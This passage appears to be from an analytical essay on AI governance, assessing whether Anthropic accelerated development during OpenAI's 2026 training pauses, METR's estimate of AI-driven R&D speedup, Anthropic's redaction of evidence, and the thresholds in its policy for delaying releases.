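Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. The release is weak evidence that Anthropic was taking advantage of the pause, since developers prepare releases long before announcing them. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI's competitors gained customers. The training pauses did not take existing products off the market, so any loss of customers would come later, if OpenAI's next models were late or less capable.

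There is better evidence that Anthropic's development was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems helping with the research. The acceleration began before OpenAI paused, so it was not a response to the pauses, but Amodei's call for pacing had not visibly reversed it.

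A developer working at twice the old speed that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 1.8 years at the old speed. A single delay of the length Anthropic has announced would therefore offset only a small part of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Keeping the details secret may slow rivals down, but it also gives them less reason to trust that Anthropic is limiting its own pace.

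METR's finding is also relevant to Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a significant lead. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic based its definition of a "highly capable" model on whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying she thinks Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. METR's estimate doesn't settle whether it has, because the estimate uses a later comparison period and doesn't attribute all of the acceleration to AI.

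McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. The July version of Anthropic's policy still had an appendix on competitors. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are within a few months of each other, so Anthropic could conclude that it had crossed the threshold but had no significant lead. That promise would then not require it to wait.
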